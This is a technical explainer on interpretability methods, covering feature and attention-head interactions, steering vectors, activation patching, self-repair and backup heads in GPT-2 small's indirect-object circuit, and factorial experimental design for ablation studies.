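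Combining many steering vectors runs into the same problem, because each added vector makes the combined edit larger. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) compares several ways of combining vectors for different traits. The traits became less visible in the text as more vectors were added, and with four traits most methods either failed to express them or expressed the opposite of what was intended. Methods that rescaled vectors to unit length kept the text much more coherent. This suggests that the size of the combined edit caused part of the failure and would have done so with any traits.

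### Coordinates

The same computation can be additive in one set of features and interactive in another. Erramilli showed this with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the transformer's computation is known exactly. Erramilli's program reports each place in a string of As, Bs and Cs where an A is directly followed by a B.

Erramilli described the model's activations in two ways. The full set of coordinates includes every variable the compiler created, among them a finished detector that is on exactly when the pattern is present. The restricted set contains only the detector's inputs, which give the previous letter and the current letter. With the full set, an additive model predicted the detector perfectly across all 243 possible strings. With the restricted set, the best additive model explained only about half of the variation. Allowing products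 of two coordinates restored a perfect fit, and the fitting procedure picked out the right product:

(previous letter is A) × (current letter is B)

The additive model explains about half of the detector's variance. Let a be 1 if the previous letter is A and b be 1 if the current letter is B, with both 0 otherwise. The detector's value is ab. If all letters are equally likely, the best additive approximation is a/3 + b/3 − 1/9. It predicts 5/9 when the pattern is present and 2/9 when only one of the conditions holds. Its variance is 4/81, half the detector's variance of 8/81.

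Erramilli also checked that the model's output depended on the detector. Deleting the detector from the final activation destroyed the output. Replacing it with the additive approximation brought R² back to only about 0.55, while the version that included the product restored the output completely.

So whether "previous letter is A" and "current letter is B" interact depends on whether the features include a detector for the two together. Something similar could happen with SAEs. A large dictionary might have one feature for a combination that a smaller dictionary can only represent with two, and the interaction between those two would then appear as the effect of a single feature. The choice of directions also matters in real SAEs. Ma and colleagues found weaker interactions among learned features than among random rotations of them.

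Compiled models are a poor guide to how common interactions are in trained language models, which are less neatly organised. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 Tracr programs from a benchmark for interpretability methods. In 99 of them, they found practically no interaction between any component and the signal flowing around it. Tracr stores each variable in its own perpendicular set of directions, and each operation reads only the variables it needs.

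### The scale of the score

Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 50%, and each of two features adds 1 to the logit of the right answer relative to the alternative. This relative logit equals the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right answer. It starts at 0 and rises to 1 with either feature alone and 2 with both, so the probability rises to 73.1% and 88.1% respectively. The effects add exactly in logits but not in probability. Each feature alone raises the probability by 23.1 percentage points, but the two together raise it by 38.1 instead of 46.2, an interaction of −8.1 points.

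On a harder question, the same features appear to reinforce each other. If the log-odds start at −4, the probability rises from 1.8% to 4.7% with one feature and to 11.9% with both, and the interaction is +4.2 points. A researcher who measured accuracy could conclude that the features were redundant on an easy benchmark and synergistic on a hard one, even though their effects on the log-odds were the same on both.

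CorrSteer raised refusals on Llama-3.1 8B by 17 percentage points, also from near zero, which is an increase of 3.4 in log-odds. If thirty features contributed equally and independently on that scale, each would add about 0.11 in log-odds, and steering one alone would raise refusals by less than 0.1 percentage points.

There is some evidence that log-odds are a natural scale for steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say things typical of a certain personality, such as a narcissistic one. They varied the steering strength m and the number N of example answers in the prompt, and described the results with the formula

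log-odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where a, b, γ and α are constants fitted to the data. No term contains both m and N, so steering and examples do not interact in log-odds. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The fit holds only over a moderate range of strengths, and the experiment combined one steering vector with a prompt. It did not test two features together.

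Other interactions persist in log-odds. A reasoning feature studied by He and colleagues raised GSM8K accuracy far more with a direct prompt than with a step-by-step one. The ceiling at 100% does not explain this difference, because the gain also shrinks in log-odds, from 2.2 with the direct prompt to 0.1 with the step-by-step one. The feature and the step-by-step prompt are therefore largely redundant, unless faulty or unsolvable questions put the real ceiling barely above the 96.5% that the model reached.

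A change of scale, meaning any transformation that keeps higher scores higher, can stretch or compress differences between scores but cannot reverse or eliminate them. It can therefore remove an interaction between two features, making their effects additive, only if each feature raises the score in both backgrounds, lowers it in both, or leaves it unchanged in both. For two features at fixed strengths, some scale will always make the effects additive if this condition is met.

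In the three-feature example, rescaling the scores 0, 6 and 7 to 0, 1 and 2 removes the interaction between A and B. No rescaling can remove the interaction between A and C, because C adds nothing alone but adds 5 points when A is on. Rescaling also can't remove an interaction that reverses the sign of an effect. For instance, one backup head in GPT-2 lowers the score by 0.36 logits in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the main copying heads are gone.

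A finer measurement can sometimes reveal additive effects that rescaling cannot. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly only if the right answer's logit rises by at least 1.5, and that two features each raise it by 1. If the answer is scored as right or wrong, neither feature has an effect alone but the two together produce a correct answer, which looks like serial dependence. No rescaling of the scores 0 and 1 can change that pattern, but recording the logit shows that the two features make equal, additive contributions.

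A scale on which the effects add up is much harder to find with more than two features, because it has to work for every combination at once. With only two, so many patterns of results can be made additive that finding such a scale afterwards is weak evidence that the features act independently. The researcher should therefore choose the scale in advance, based on the question. Logits are usually better for studying how features combine inside the model, and accuracy for deciding which features are worth switching on.

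## What removing components one at a time misses

The sentence about Alice and Bob is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). How GPT-2 small does this task is probably the most closely studied behaviour of any language model. Researchers working on it remove attention heads rather than steer SAE features. But because they have removed heads singly, in pairs and in whole groups, we can check what the one-at-a-time tests missed.

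### The task and its heads

An IOI prompt names two people and then repeats one of the names. The correct next word is the other name, which is "Bob" in the Alice-and-Bob sentence. The score is the same logit difference as before. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets roughly 80% of such prompts right.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced the behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted them into seven classes. Three of the classes share a row in the table because they all help detect the repeated name.

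| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, previous-token and induction heads | 9 | Detect that "Alice" has occurred twice |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer later heads away from the repeated name |
| Primary name movers | 3 | Copy the remaining name, "Bob", to the output |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Contribute mainly when the primary name movers are missing |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logits of names that other heads have copied |

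The negative name movers reduce the score on this task, but they may still be useful on ordinary text because they seem to keep the model from copying too confidently. Researchers label each head by its layer and its position in that layer, so L9H9 is head 9 of layer 9.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they removed other heads as a group. With all three primary name movers gone, other heads took over much of the copying. The researchers labelled eight of these as backups, using a cut-off they called arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like the primary name movers. The other four vary, and one, L11H2, pushes the model towards the wrong name when the circuit is intact.

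McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw the same thing happen with whole layers. When they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would have been an obvious reason for a model to learn backups.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair in several families of models. It was usually incomplete, and its size varied widely from prompt to prompt. It did not always depend on a backup head. Removing a head changes the size of the activation, so the final normalisation rescales everything else. Some neurons that normally erase part of a head's contribution also erase less when that contribution is missing.

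Self-repair makes removal effects hard to interpret. If a backup component compensates for the loss of an attention head, removing either one alone has little effect, so both look unimportant.

### Two ways to patch the same head

Researchers often remove a head by activation patching, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls an interchange intervention. The replacement activation comes from another prompt, called the corrupted prompt. For IOI, this prompt usually has the same wording but new names, each of which appears only once.

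The patch can go in either direction. Noising runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one head's output with its output on the corrupted prompt. The head's effect is the resulting drop in score. Denoising runs the model on the corrupted prompt but restores the head's original output, and the effect is the rise in score. Most studies use noising. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the two procedures measure different quantities.

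Let Y(r, h) be the score, where h is the head's output and r is everything that reaches the later layers without passing through the head. That includes the residual stream from earlier layers and the other heads in the same layer. Write 1 for values from the original prompt and 0 for values from the corrupted one. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

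noising effect − denoising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

The right-hand side is the formula for the interaction between two features, with the head and its surroundings in place of A and B. Denoising therefore measures the head's solo effect, which Vaidvanathan and colleagues call the pure indirect effect. Noising measures its removal effect, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. Separating the pure indirect effect from the interaction takes four runs, made up of two ordinary runs and one patch in each direction.

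The curvature bound from the previous section applies here too, with the changes in h and r between the two prompts as the two edits. If either change is zero, or if the later layers respond additively to them, noising and denoising agree.

They often differ greatly in GPT-2 small. The table gives each head's average effect in logits over 1,000 pairs of prompts and its rank among all 144 heads.

| Head | Class | Denoising (pure effect) | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
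|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Primary | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Primary | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L10H7 | Negative | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of any head, but the interaction cancels nearly all of it, so a study that used only noising would report an effect of 0.294 logits. For L9H6, the interaction is larger than the pure effect, so the effect measured by noising changes sign and a head that copies the right name looks harmful.

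The negative name movers may explain part of this. On the original prompt, they suppress "Bob" after L9H9 and L9H6 copy it, so corrupting either of those two heads also removes some of the suppression. The corrupted prompt does not contain "Bob", so the negative heads probably do little to suppress the name when a patch introduces it.

The induction head L5H5 has the opposite pattern. Restoring its output in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because the rest of the circuit cannot use it without a repeated name. Corrupting its output in an original run breaks an otherwise complete chain and causes a drop of more than one logit. This is an example, in a real model, of the AND gate described in the first section.

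### What each ranking leaves out

Suppose a researcher tried to recover the 26-head circuit by keeping the 26 heads with the highest effects. Ranking them by noising would include all nine heads that detect the repeated name, but miss the primary name mover L9H6 and four of the eight backups. Ranking them by denoising would include all three primary name movers and seven of the backups, but only one of the nine detecting heads, L5H5. Both rankings would leave out the negative name movers, whose effects are negative under both methods.

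The two rankings disagree more on some prompts than on others. Vaidvanathan and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the rankings across all attention heads, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In Greater-Than, one of the tasks in the table, the model has to complete the year in which an event ended.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
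|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swap | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Greater-Than | The start year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | New names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The start year now ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

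The pattern in GPT-2 small fits the curvature bound. Similar prompts produce similar activations, which leaves little room for an interaction.

Choosing very similar prompts makes the rankings agree, but it also changes what the experiment can detect. When the two names are only swapped, one name still occurs twice, so a head that detects repetition does much the same thing on both prompts. All four induction heads then drop out of the top 26, including L5H5, which ranks second when the names are new. Using similar prompts therefore removes the interaction, but also the evidence that these heads matter.

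A head's pure effect also varies from prompt to prompt. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts was larger than its average.

### Removing groups of heads

The four-run formula detects an interaction between a head and the rest of the model, but it doesn't show which other heads are involved. To find out, researchers have to remove heads together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) and a study by Erramilli both did this with the three primary and eight backup name movers. The table shows the drop in score, in logits.

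| Heads removed | Gong and colleagues | Erramilli |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.28 | 0.463 |
| Backup name movers | 0.30 | 0.350 |
| Both groups | 1.30 | 1.869 |
| Extra damage beyond the sum of the two groups | 0.72 | 1.06 |

In both studies, removing either group alone did little damage and removing both did a great deal, so the groups were redundant. (Counted as gains, the interactions are −0.72 and −1.06.) Testing the heads individually would not have revealed this redundancy. Gong and colleagues also removed each of the 11 heads by itself, and the separate effects summed to 0.67 logits, about half of the joint effect. For random sets of 11 heads, the separate effects summed to roughly the joint effect.

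The two studies differ in their prompts and in how they removed the heads. Gong and colleagues set each head's output to zero, while Erramilli's figures in the table come from replacing it with its average on prompts of the same form. Erramilli then repeated the experiment with both methods on eight types of prompt. Zeroing caused more extra damage on average (1.27 logits) than using average values (1.08 logits), so it cannot explain why Gong and colleagues found less extra damage. Differences in the prompts or in details of the procedure are more likely reasons.

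Erramilli's averages also imply that setting all three primary name movers to zero raised the score by about 0.1 logits. Even though this test removes the heads as a group, someone who ran only this test could conclude that these heads, which copy the right name, do nothing for the task.

#### The larger interaction

The primary heads interact even more strongly with the two negative name movers. This interaction, the suppression described in the previous section, is −1.83 logits. Erramilli found that it was larger than the interaction between primaries and backups on all eight types of prompt and with both ways of removing heads. There are only 6 pairs of a primary and a negative head, compared with 24 pairs of a primary and a backup, and the suppression per pair was five to seven times as strong as the interaction between a primary and a backup.

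A second experiment tested whether these interactions help predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets of heads. Erramilli measured 240 masks and fitted a model in which each group's effect depended only on how many of its own heads were missing. This model explained 75.2% of the variation across masks not used to fit it. Adding an interaction between primaries and backups raised the share to 77.4%, and adding one between primaries and negative heads raised it to 88.7%. The backup interaction may help less because it is strongest when both groups are completely removed, and most masks leave some heads of each group in place.

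These pairwise terms did not fully account for the effect of removing all three groups. Erramilli found a further three-way interaction of 0.32 logits when replacing the groups with average values, and 0.60 logits when replacing them with zeros.

#### Which heads act as backups

Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested whether the eight backup heads do more when the primary name movers fail, as their name suggests. They noised each backup head twice, once with the primaries intact and once with all three already corrupted. For three of the four backups that most resemble name movers (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), the effect of noising changed by less than 0.02 logits. For the fourth, L10H6, it increased by 0.10 logits.

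The largest changes came from heads that resemble name movers less. L10H2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 logits. L11H2's rose by 0.60 logits, going from lowering the score to raising it. That is more than half of the 1.06-logit total change across all eight backups. Much of what looks like spare name movers taking over therefore comes from a single head that no longer lowers the score.

The name movers' interactions with the rest of the model would not have predicted this. L10H10's interaction with the rest of the model is clearly negative (−0.368), which suggests redundancy, but evidently not with the three primary heads. The choice of measurement also matters, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by each head's direct contribution to the answer after the knockout, whereas noising also includes how all the later heads respond.

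#### Other groups that do not add up

The circuit as a whole interacts with the 118 heads outside it. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the circuit's 26 heads lowered the score by 4.75 logits, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the outside heads lowers the score by 1.44 logits while the circuit is working, but raises it by 1.08 once the circuit has been corrupted. A common test of a proposed circuit is to remove everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour survives. That test measures the effect of the outside heads only while the circuit is working.

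MLPs can be redundant too. A Greater-Than prompt has the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the score is the average logit of endings above 32 minus the average of the others. Replacing the output of MLP1 with its average value lowered the score by 0.374 logits, and doing the same to MLP2 lowered it by 0.517. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the two separate drops.

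The first study to map this circuit described its early MLPs mostly as a chain, in which each one uses the output of those before it. In a chain, removing two MLPs together should do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. That was true of MLP0 paired with each of the next three, but MLP2 partly compensated for both MLP1 and MLP3.

### Conditional co-ablation

Testing every combination of heads is impossible even in GPT-2 small, whose 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. Gong and colleagues ask only which other heads become more important when a group known to matter is removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, works as follows when the group is the three primary name movers.

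1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record its logits for every possible next token.
2. Remove each of the other 141 heads in turn, and measure how much the logits change.
3. Remove the three primary heads together, and record the logits again as a new reference.
4. Keep the primary heads out, remove each of the 141 heads in turn, and measure the change from the new reference.
5. For each head, subtract the change found in step 2 from the change found in step 4, and rank the heads by the result.

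The size of a change is its variance across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability p that the intact model gives each token:

size = Σ p(t) · (v(t) − v̄)²

where v(t) is the change in token t's logit and v̄ is the weighted average change. This leaves out any shift that is the same for every token, which would not affect the model's probabilities. It also means that the method does not need to know which name is correct.

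#### Why the primary heads have to go first

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of individual heads in the intact model can be insufficient to find a backup. Their proof uses a small example. Let q be 1 when the primary heads are present and 0 when they are absent, and let a be the activity of a backup, which is normally 1. The model's output depends on

q + (1 − q)a

With the primary heads present, this expression equals 1 for any value of a, so removing the backup head changes nothing and the gradient with respect to a is zero. An irrelevant head with the same activity would give the same measurements, so any score based on them would be the same for both heads. With the primary heads removed, the expression equals a, and removing the backup head then destroys the output.

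A second proof identifies what the comparison in steps 2 and 4 captures. Let D(M) be the change in the logits from removing a set of heads M. As in the three-feature example, D(M) is a sum of terms: one for each head in M, one for each pair, one for each triple, and so on. Now let S be the set of primary heads and u another head. In the difference

D(S and u) − D(S)

every term that does not involve u appears twice and cancels. What remains is the effect of removing u alone, plus every interaction between u and one or more heads in S. Subtracting the effect of u alone leaves the sum of those interactions. With three primary heads there are seven of them: three pairs, three triples and one involving all four heads.

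The method gets this sum from two tests per head, without measuring the seven terms separately. After the first run over the prompts, it needs 283 more, whereas measuring only the pairs would take 567. But positive and negative interactions can cancel within the sum, so a head could interact strongly with individual primaries and still receive a low score.

#### How well it finds the backups

The researchers scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 by chance. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, and the best score based on the intact model alone reached 0.665. Ranking heads by step 4 without the subtraction reached 0.758, because that ranking mixes backups with heads that always matter.

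The list is less accurate than its AUC suggests. Only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were documented backups, though some of the others may be backups that the original study did not label. A much simpler method, which ranks heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the primary heads, did almost as well, with an AUC of 0.93 and without removing any heads.

In a further test, Gong and colleagues removed each method's top eight heads together with the primaries, and compared the resulting scores with those from removing the documented backups. Conditional co-ablation came closest, with an average difference of 0.99 logits, compared with 1.24 for random heads and 1.79 for the simpler method.

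They also checked that the selected heads carry out the repair. After removing the primaries, they held the eight heads at the outputs they produced in the intact model, so that they could not respond to the removal. The score fell by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 when the documented backups were held fixed and 0.27 (standard deviation 0.37) when eight random heads were.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. In 12 tests on four groups of heads in GPT-2 small, the method's ranking agreed with a direct measurement of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. In eight other models, the method added heads to a known group that helps to continue repeated sequences. In every model, removing these heads along with the group did more damage than removing random extra heads. But a gradient method that never removed the known group did slightly better. Averaged over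 model families, its choices did 6.86 times as much damage as random ones, compared with 6.70 for the method above.

### Does ablation create the interactions?

Ablating a component may produce activations that did not occur in training. Later layers could be responding to these unfamiliar activations, so when another component appears to take over as a backup, this might be a side effect of the ablation.

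In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) argue that replacing a component's output can harm a model both by deleting information that later layers need and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement that does the least harm. For the median component on the IOI task, this constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeros and 33.0% as much as average values. Most of the damage measured by setting a typical component to zero therefore doesn't come from losing the information it carried.

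Erramilli found an extreme case in a compiled Tracr model. One coordinate was on when a condition was true, and another was on when it was false. Setting both to zero created a state that never occurs in normal operation, and the model's output then predicted the right answer worse than a constant guess would.

Gong and colleagues tested this objection by repeating the search for backups with average values, outputs from random prompts, and random noise of a typical size instead of zeros. The AUC was between 0.961 and 0.974, higher than the 0.941 with zeros.

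They also checked whether any equally disruptive removal would produce the same ranking. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they chose the 16 that best matched the primary name movers in damage to the score, overall change in the output and depth in the model. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads.

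To control for the rescaling caused by normalisation, the researchers also held the scaling factors at their values from the intact model. The AUC rose to 0.983, and the backups kept about 80% of their increase in importance, so rescaling had produced only a small part of that increase.

Backup heads also begin to compensate well before the primary heads are completely removed. Gong and colleagues gradually reduced the primary heads' outputs and measured how much damage removing a backup head then did. The average damage was 0.047 logits with the primaries at full strength, 0.062 with their outputs reduced by a quarter, and 0.104 with the primaries removed. Removing random heads did not become more damaging as the primaries' outputs were reduced.

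Vaidvanathan and colleagues avoided artificial values in their IOI experiments by taking every replacement from a real prompt. Each replacement was normal on its own but abnormal in combination with outputs from another prompt, so some spoofing could remain. None of the three studies measured the interactions by replacing outputs with the least harmful constants, as Li and Janson recommend. The controls make it unlikely that the backup and suppression effects are only artefacts, but the size of these effects in logits could change considerably with a less disruptive way of removing heads.

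## Factorial and fractional experiments on features

Researchers found the backups in GPT-2 small by removing groups of heads that they already suspected of working together. With a newly found set of features, they often don't know which ones to suspect. Agricultural scientists faced a similar problem a century ago, when they wanted to know how treatments affected a crop in combination. They developed a method of changing several factors in the same run according to a plan, then separating the effects by arithmetic.

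### Asking several questions at once

In 1926 John Russell, director of the Rothamsted experimental station in England, advised experimenters that "only one question should be asked at a time". Ronald Fisher, a statistician at Rothamsted, published the opposite view in the same journal that year. He recommended growing the crop under every combination of the treatments, which is now called a factorial experiment, and this approach replaced Russell's. Frey (2008) quotes both views in *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems*, a lecture given at MIT. Fisher's colleague Frank Yates worked out efficient ways to analyse the results, and in 1945 David Finney showed how to run only a chosen fraction of the combinations.

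The statistician George Box described a factory test of ball bearings. Their relative lifetime was 18 in the standard design, 23 with one design change, 21 with another, and 106 with both. Engineers who tried the changes one at a time would have seen two small improvements and missed the fivefold increase from combining them.

A feature that can be on or off is a factor with two levels, so k features have 2ᵏ combinations. Testing them all is practical when k is small. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) reports the effect of removing each of the 31 non-empty subsets of five attention heads.

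### The eight runs as a factorial design

The three-feature example is a full factorial experiment. In the table, + means a feature is on and − means it is off. The sign in an interaction column is the product of the signs of the features involved.

| Features on | Gain | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |
| A | 6 | + | − | − | − | − | + | + |
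| B | 6 | − | + | − | − | + | − | + |
| C | 0 | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| A, B | 7 | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| A, C | 11 | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| B, C | 6 | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| A, B, C | 15 | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| **Contrast** | | 6.75 | 4.25 | 3.25 | −1.75 | 3.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The contrast for a column is the average gain in its four + runs minus the average gain in its four − runs. For A, this is

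(6 + 7 + 11 + 15)/4 − (0 + 6 + 0 + 6)/4 = 9.75 − 3 = 6.75

A's main effect is 6.75 points, the average of the 6, 1, 11 and 9 points that A adds in its four backgrounds. The main effects of B and C are 4.25 and 3.25, so B ranks above C. The solo effects gave the same order for B and C, but the removal effects did not.

The interaction between A and B is −5 with C off and −2 with C on, which averages −3.5. Switching B on therefore reduces A's average effect by 3.5 points, from 8.5 to 5. The table gives half of this change, −1.75, because the usual factorial convention reports the distance from A's main effect, and 5 is 1.75 below the main effect of 6.75. Likewise, the average changes for A with C and for B with C are 6.5 and 1.5, and the table gives 3.25 and 0.75. The three-feature interaction of 3 is divided by four. Anyone comparing interactions between papers has to check which convention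 each one uses.

The main effects sum to 14.25, while the total gain is 15. The difference of 0.75 is the three-feature contrast. Main effects are therefore not shares of the total gain, though they can come close when interactions are small.

### Why every run counts for every effect

Each contrast uses all eight runs and is the difference between two averages of four. If each score has independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation of each contrast is √(σ²/4 + σ²/4), or about 0.71σ.

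A researcher could instead use the same eight runs to test one feature at a time, running the baseline, A, B and C twice each. Each solo effect would then be the difference between two averages of two runs, with a standard deviation of σ. Matching the factorial design's 0.71σ would take 16 runs, which is the factor-of-two gain in efficiency over "single question methods" that Frey gives for three factors. With k features the factor is (k + 1)/2, or 8.5 for 16 features, if one-at-a-time testing repeats every run equally often.

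The two methods estimate the same quantity only if the features are additive. In the example, one-at-a-time tests estimate C's solo effect, which is 0, while factorial tests estimate its main effect, which is 3.25, and more precise measurement would not remove this difference. C's solo effect can also be estimated from the eight runs, but the direct estimate uses only two of them, so its standard deviation is 1.41σ.

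### The same data, two sets of coefficients

Researchers often analyse such runs by regression, and the software's coefficients depend on how they code the features. With 0 for off and 1 for on, the eight gains fit the equation

v = 6A + 6B + 0C − 5AB + 5AC + 0BC + 3ABC

With −1 for off and +1 for on, the same gains fit

v = 6.375 + 3.375A + 2.125B + 1.625C − 0.875AB + 1.625AC + 0.375BC + 0.375ABC

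Both equations reproduce every run exactly. In the 0/1 version, the coefficient of C is its solo effect, because every interaction term vanishes when the other features are at 0. In the −1/+1 version, zero is halfway between off and on, so the coefficient reflects an average over backgrounds. It is half the main effect, because going from −1 to +1 is a step of two. A third option is to code on as 0 and off as −1, which makes the coefficients of A, B and C their removal effects of 9, 4 and 8. If a paper reports "the coefficient of feature C" without giving the coding, the coefficient could be any of the three.

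Dropping the interaction terms also changes the coefficients in the 0/1 version, from 6, 6 and 0 to 6.75, 4.25 and 3.25. The data and coding are the same, but the regression now estimates main effects instead of solo effects. In the −1/+1 version, the remaining coefficients don't change because the columns of the design are uncorrelated.

The −1/+1 version also makes it easy to measure how far the features are from additive. Each squared coefficient is that term's contribution to the variance of the gain across the eight runs. The three main effects account for 83% of the variance and the interactions for 17%. Ma and colleagues use the interactions' share as their measure of interaction among SAE features, again giving every mask equal weight. In this example, a 17% share is enough to reverse the order of B and C between the solo and the removal effects.

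### When the average is worth having

A's main effect of 6.75 points doesn't match its effect in any of the four backgrounds. Whether that matters depends on the question.

The average suits a researcher screening many features to decide which to study further, or one who must decide whether to use A before knowing whether B and C will be used. It also supports a claim that a feature's effect is general, as long as the effects being averaged are similar. If a feature adds 5 points in half of its backgrounds and subtracts 5 in the others, its main effect is zero, and only the interactions show that the feature matters.

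If the background is known, the relevant measure is A's effect in that background, not its main effect. Steering A adds 9 points for a developer who will certainly steer B and C, and 6 points for one who will steer nothing else.

This problem grows with the number of features. With 16 features, 92% of all masks have between 5 and 11 of them on. In an ablation experiment, only one of the 65,536 masks leaves the model unaltered. The main effects therefore describe a model that has lost about half of the features under study, which no user will ever run. Some combinations may also never occur on any text, such as two features switched off together when normally one of them is always active. Researchers could give more weight to backgrounds that occur often on real prompts, but they would then no longer be measuring the standard main effect.

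### Prompts, seeds and repeat runs

Soil varies across a field, so field trials divide the field into blocks and test every treatment in each one. Foster's 2009 MIT thesis, *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*, gives the example of running the same experiment in two factories, so that differences between the factories don't affect the comparisons within each.

Prompts can serve as blocks in the same way. Suppose that feature A raises the logit difference from 4.0 to 4.5 on an easy prompt and from −1.0 to −0.4 on a hard one. A's effect is 0.5 on the easy prompt and 0.6 on the hard one. But if the researcher ran the hard prompt only with A off and the easy prompt only with A on, the difference would be 5.5, nearly all of it due to the prompts. To avoid this, the researcher can run every mask on every prompt, calculate the contrasts for each prompt separately, and average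 them.

The standard error of a contrast can then be calculated from its spread across prompts, using the number of prompts as the sample size, however many masks there are. The formula for independent noise no longer applies, because every score uses the same prompts. The spread can also show that a feature with a small average effect helps on some prompts and does harm on others.

A repeat run is useful only if something varies between the repeats. If the model always picks its most likely next token, running the same mask on the same prompt again gives the same answer. If it samples its tokens at random, repeats with new seeds measure the noise from sampling. Neither kind of repeat measures how much the results depend on which features were selected. When Cho and colleagues reselected CorrSteer's features with different seeds, accuracy on GSM8K varied by 24 points. Repeating the runs within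 one of those selections would not have shown most of that variation.

### Running half of the combinations

Suppose that the researcher can afford only four of the eight runs, and chooses A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together. These are the runs with a + in the ABC column, and each feature is on in two of them and off in two. The gains are 6, 6, 0 and 15, and the contrasts are

A: (6 + 15)/2 − (6 + 0)/2 = 7.5

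B: (6 + 15)/2 − (6 + 0)/2 = 7.5

C: (0 + 15)/2 − (6 + 6)/2 = 1.5

B now looks exactly as important as A, and C looks almost irrelevant. In these four rows of the table of signs, the column for B is identical to the column for AC, so no calculation can separate the two effects. B's estimate is therefore the sum of its main effect and the interaction between A and C, or 4.25 + 3.25 = 7.5. Statisticians call this aliasing. A's estimate likewise includes the BC interaction (6.75 + 0.75), and C's includes the AB interaction (3.25 − 1.75).

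The other four runs would help, but more prompts or repeat runs would only measure the same sum more precisely. In those four runs (none, AB, AC and BC), every interaction enters with the opposite sign, and the estimates are 6 for A, 1 for B and 5 for C. A researcher who happened to choose this half would conclude that C was five times as important as B.

Running the second half after the first is called a fold-over, because each new run reverses every feature's setting from an earlier run. B's main effect is the average of its two estimates, (7.5 + 1)/2 = 4.25, and the AC interaction is half their difference, (7.5 − 1)/2 = 3.25.

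Even one extra run can show that an additive model is wrong. Based on the first four runs, the additive model predicts a gain of −1.5 with every feature off. That gain is zero by definition, so the model must be wrong, but this check does not identify which features interact.

### Generators and resolution

For larger sets, experimenters construct a fraction from rules called generators. To fit four features into eight runs, they write out the full design for A, B and C, and then switch D on or off according to the product of the other three signs:

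D = ABC

Any column multiplied by itself is all plus signs, so multiplying both sides of D = ABC by D gives I = ABCD, where I is a column of plus signs. This equation gives every alias in the design. Multiplying it by A gives A = BCD, so A's main effect is mixed with a three-feature interaction. Multiplying it by AB gives AB = CD, so those two interactions are mixed.

Each further generator halves the number of runs and adds more strings of letters that equal I. The design's resolution is the length of the shortest such string, written as a Roman numeral.

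| Resolution | Main effects can mix with | Pairwise interactions can mix with |
|---|---|---|
| III | Pairwise interactions | Main effects and other interactions |
| IV | Three-feature interactions | Other pairwise interactions |
| V | Four-feature interactions | Three-feature interactions |

The four-run design for A, B and C has resolution III because its only string, ABC, has three letters. At this resolution, eight runs can test up to seven features, one for each column of the table of signs. Adding a complete fold-over raises a resolution III design to resolution IV, because interactions between pairs of features then cancel out of the main effects.

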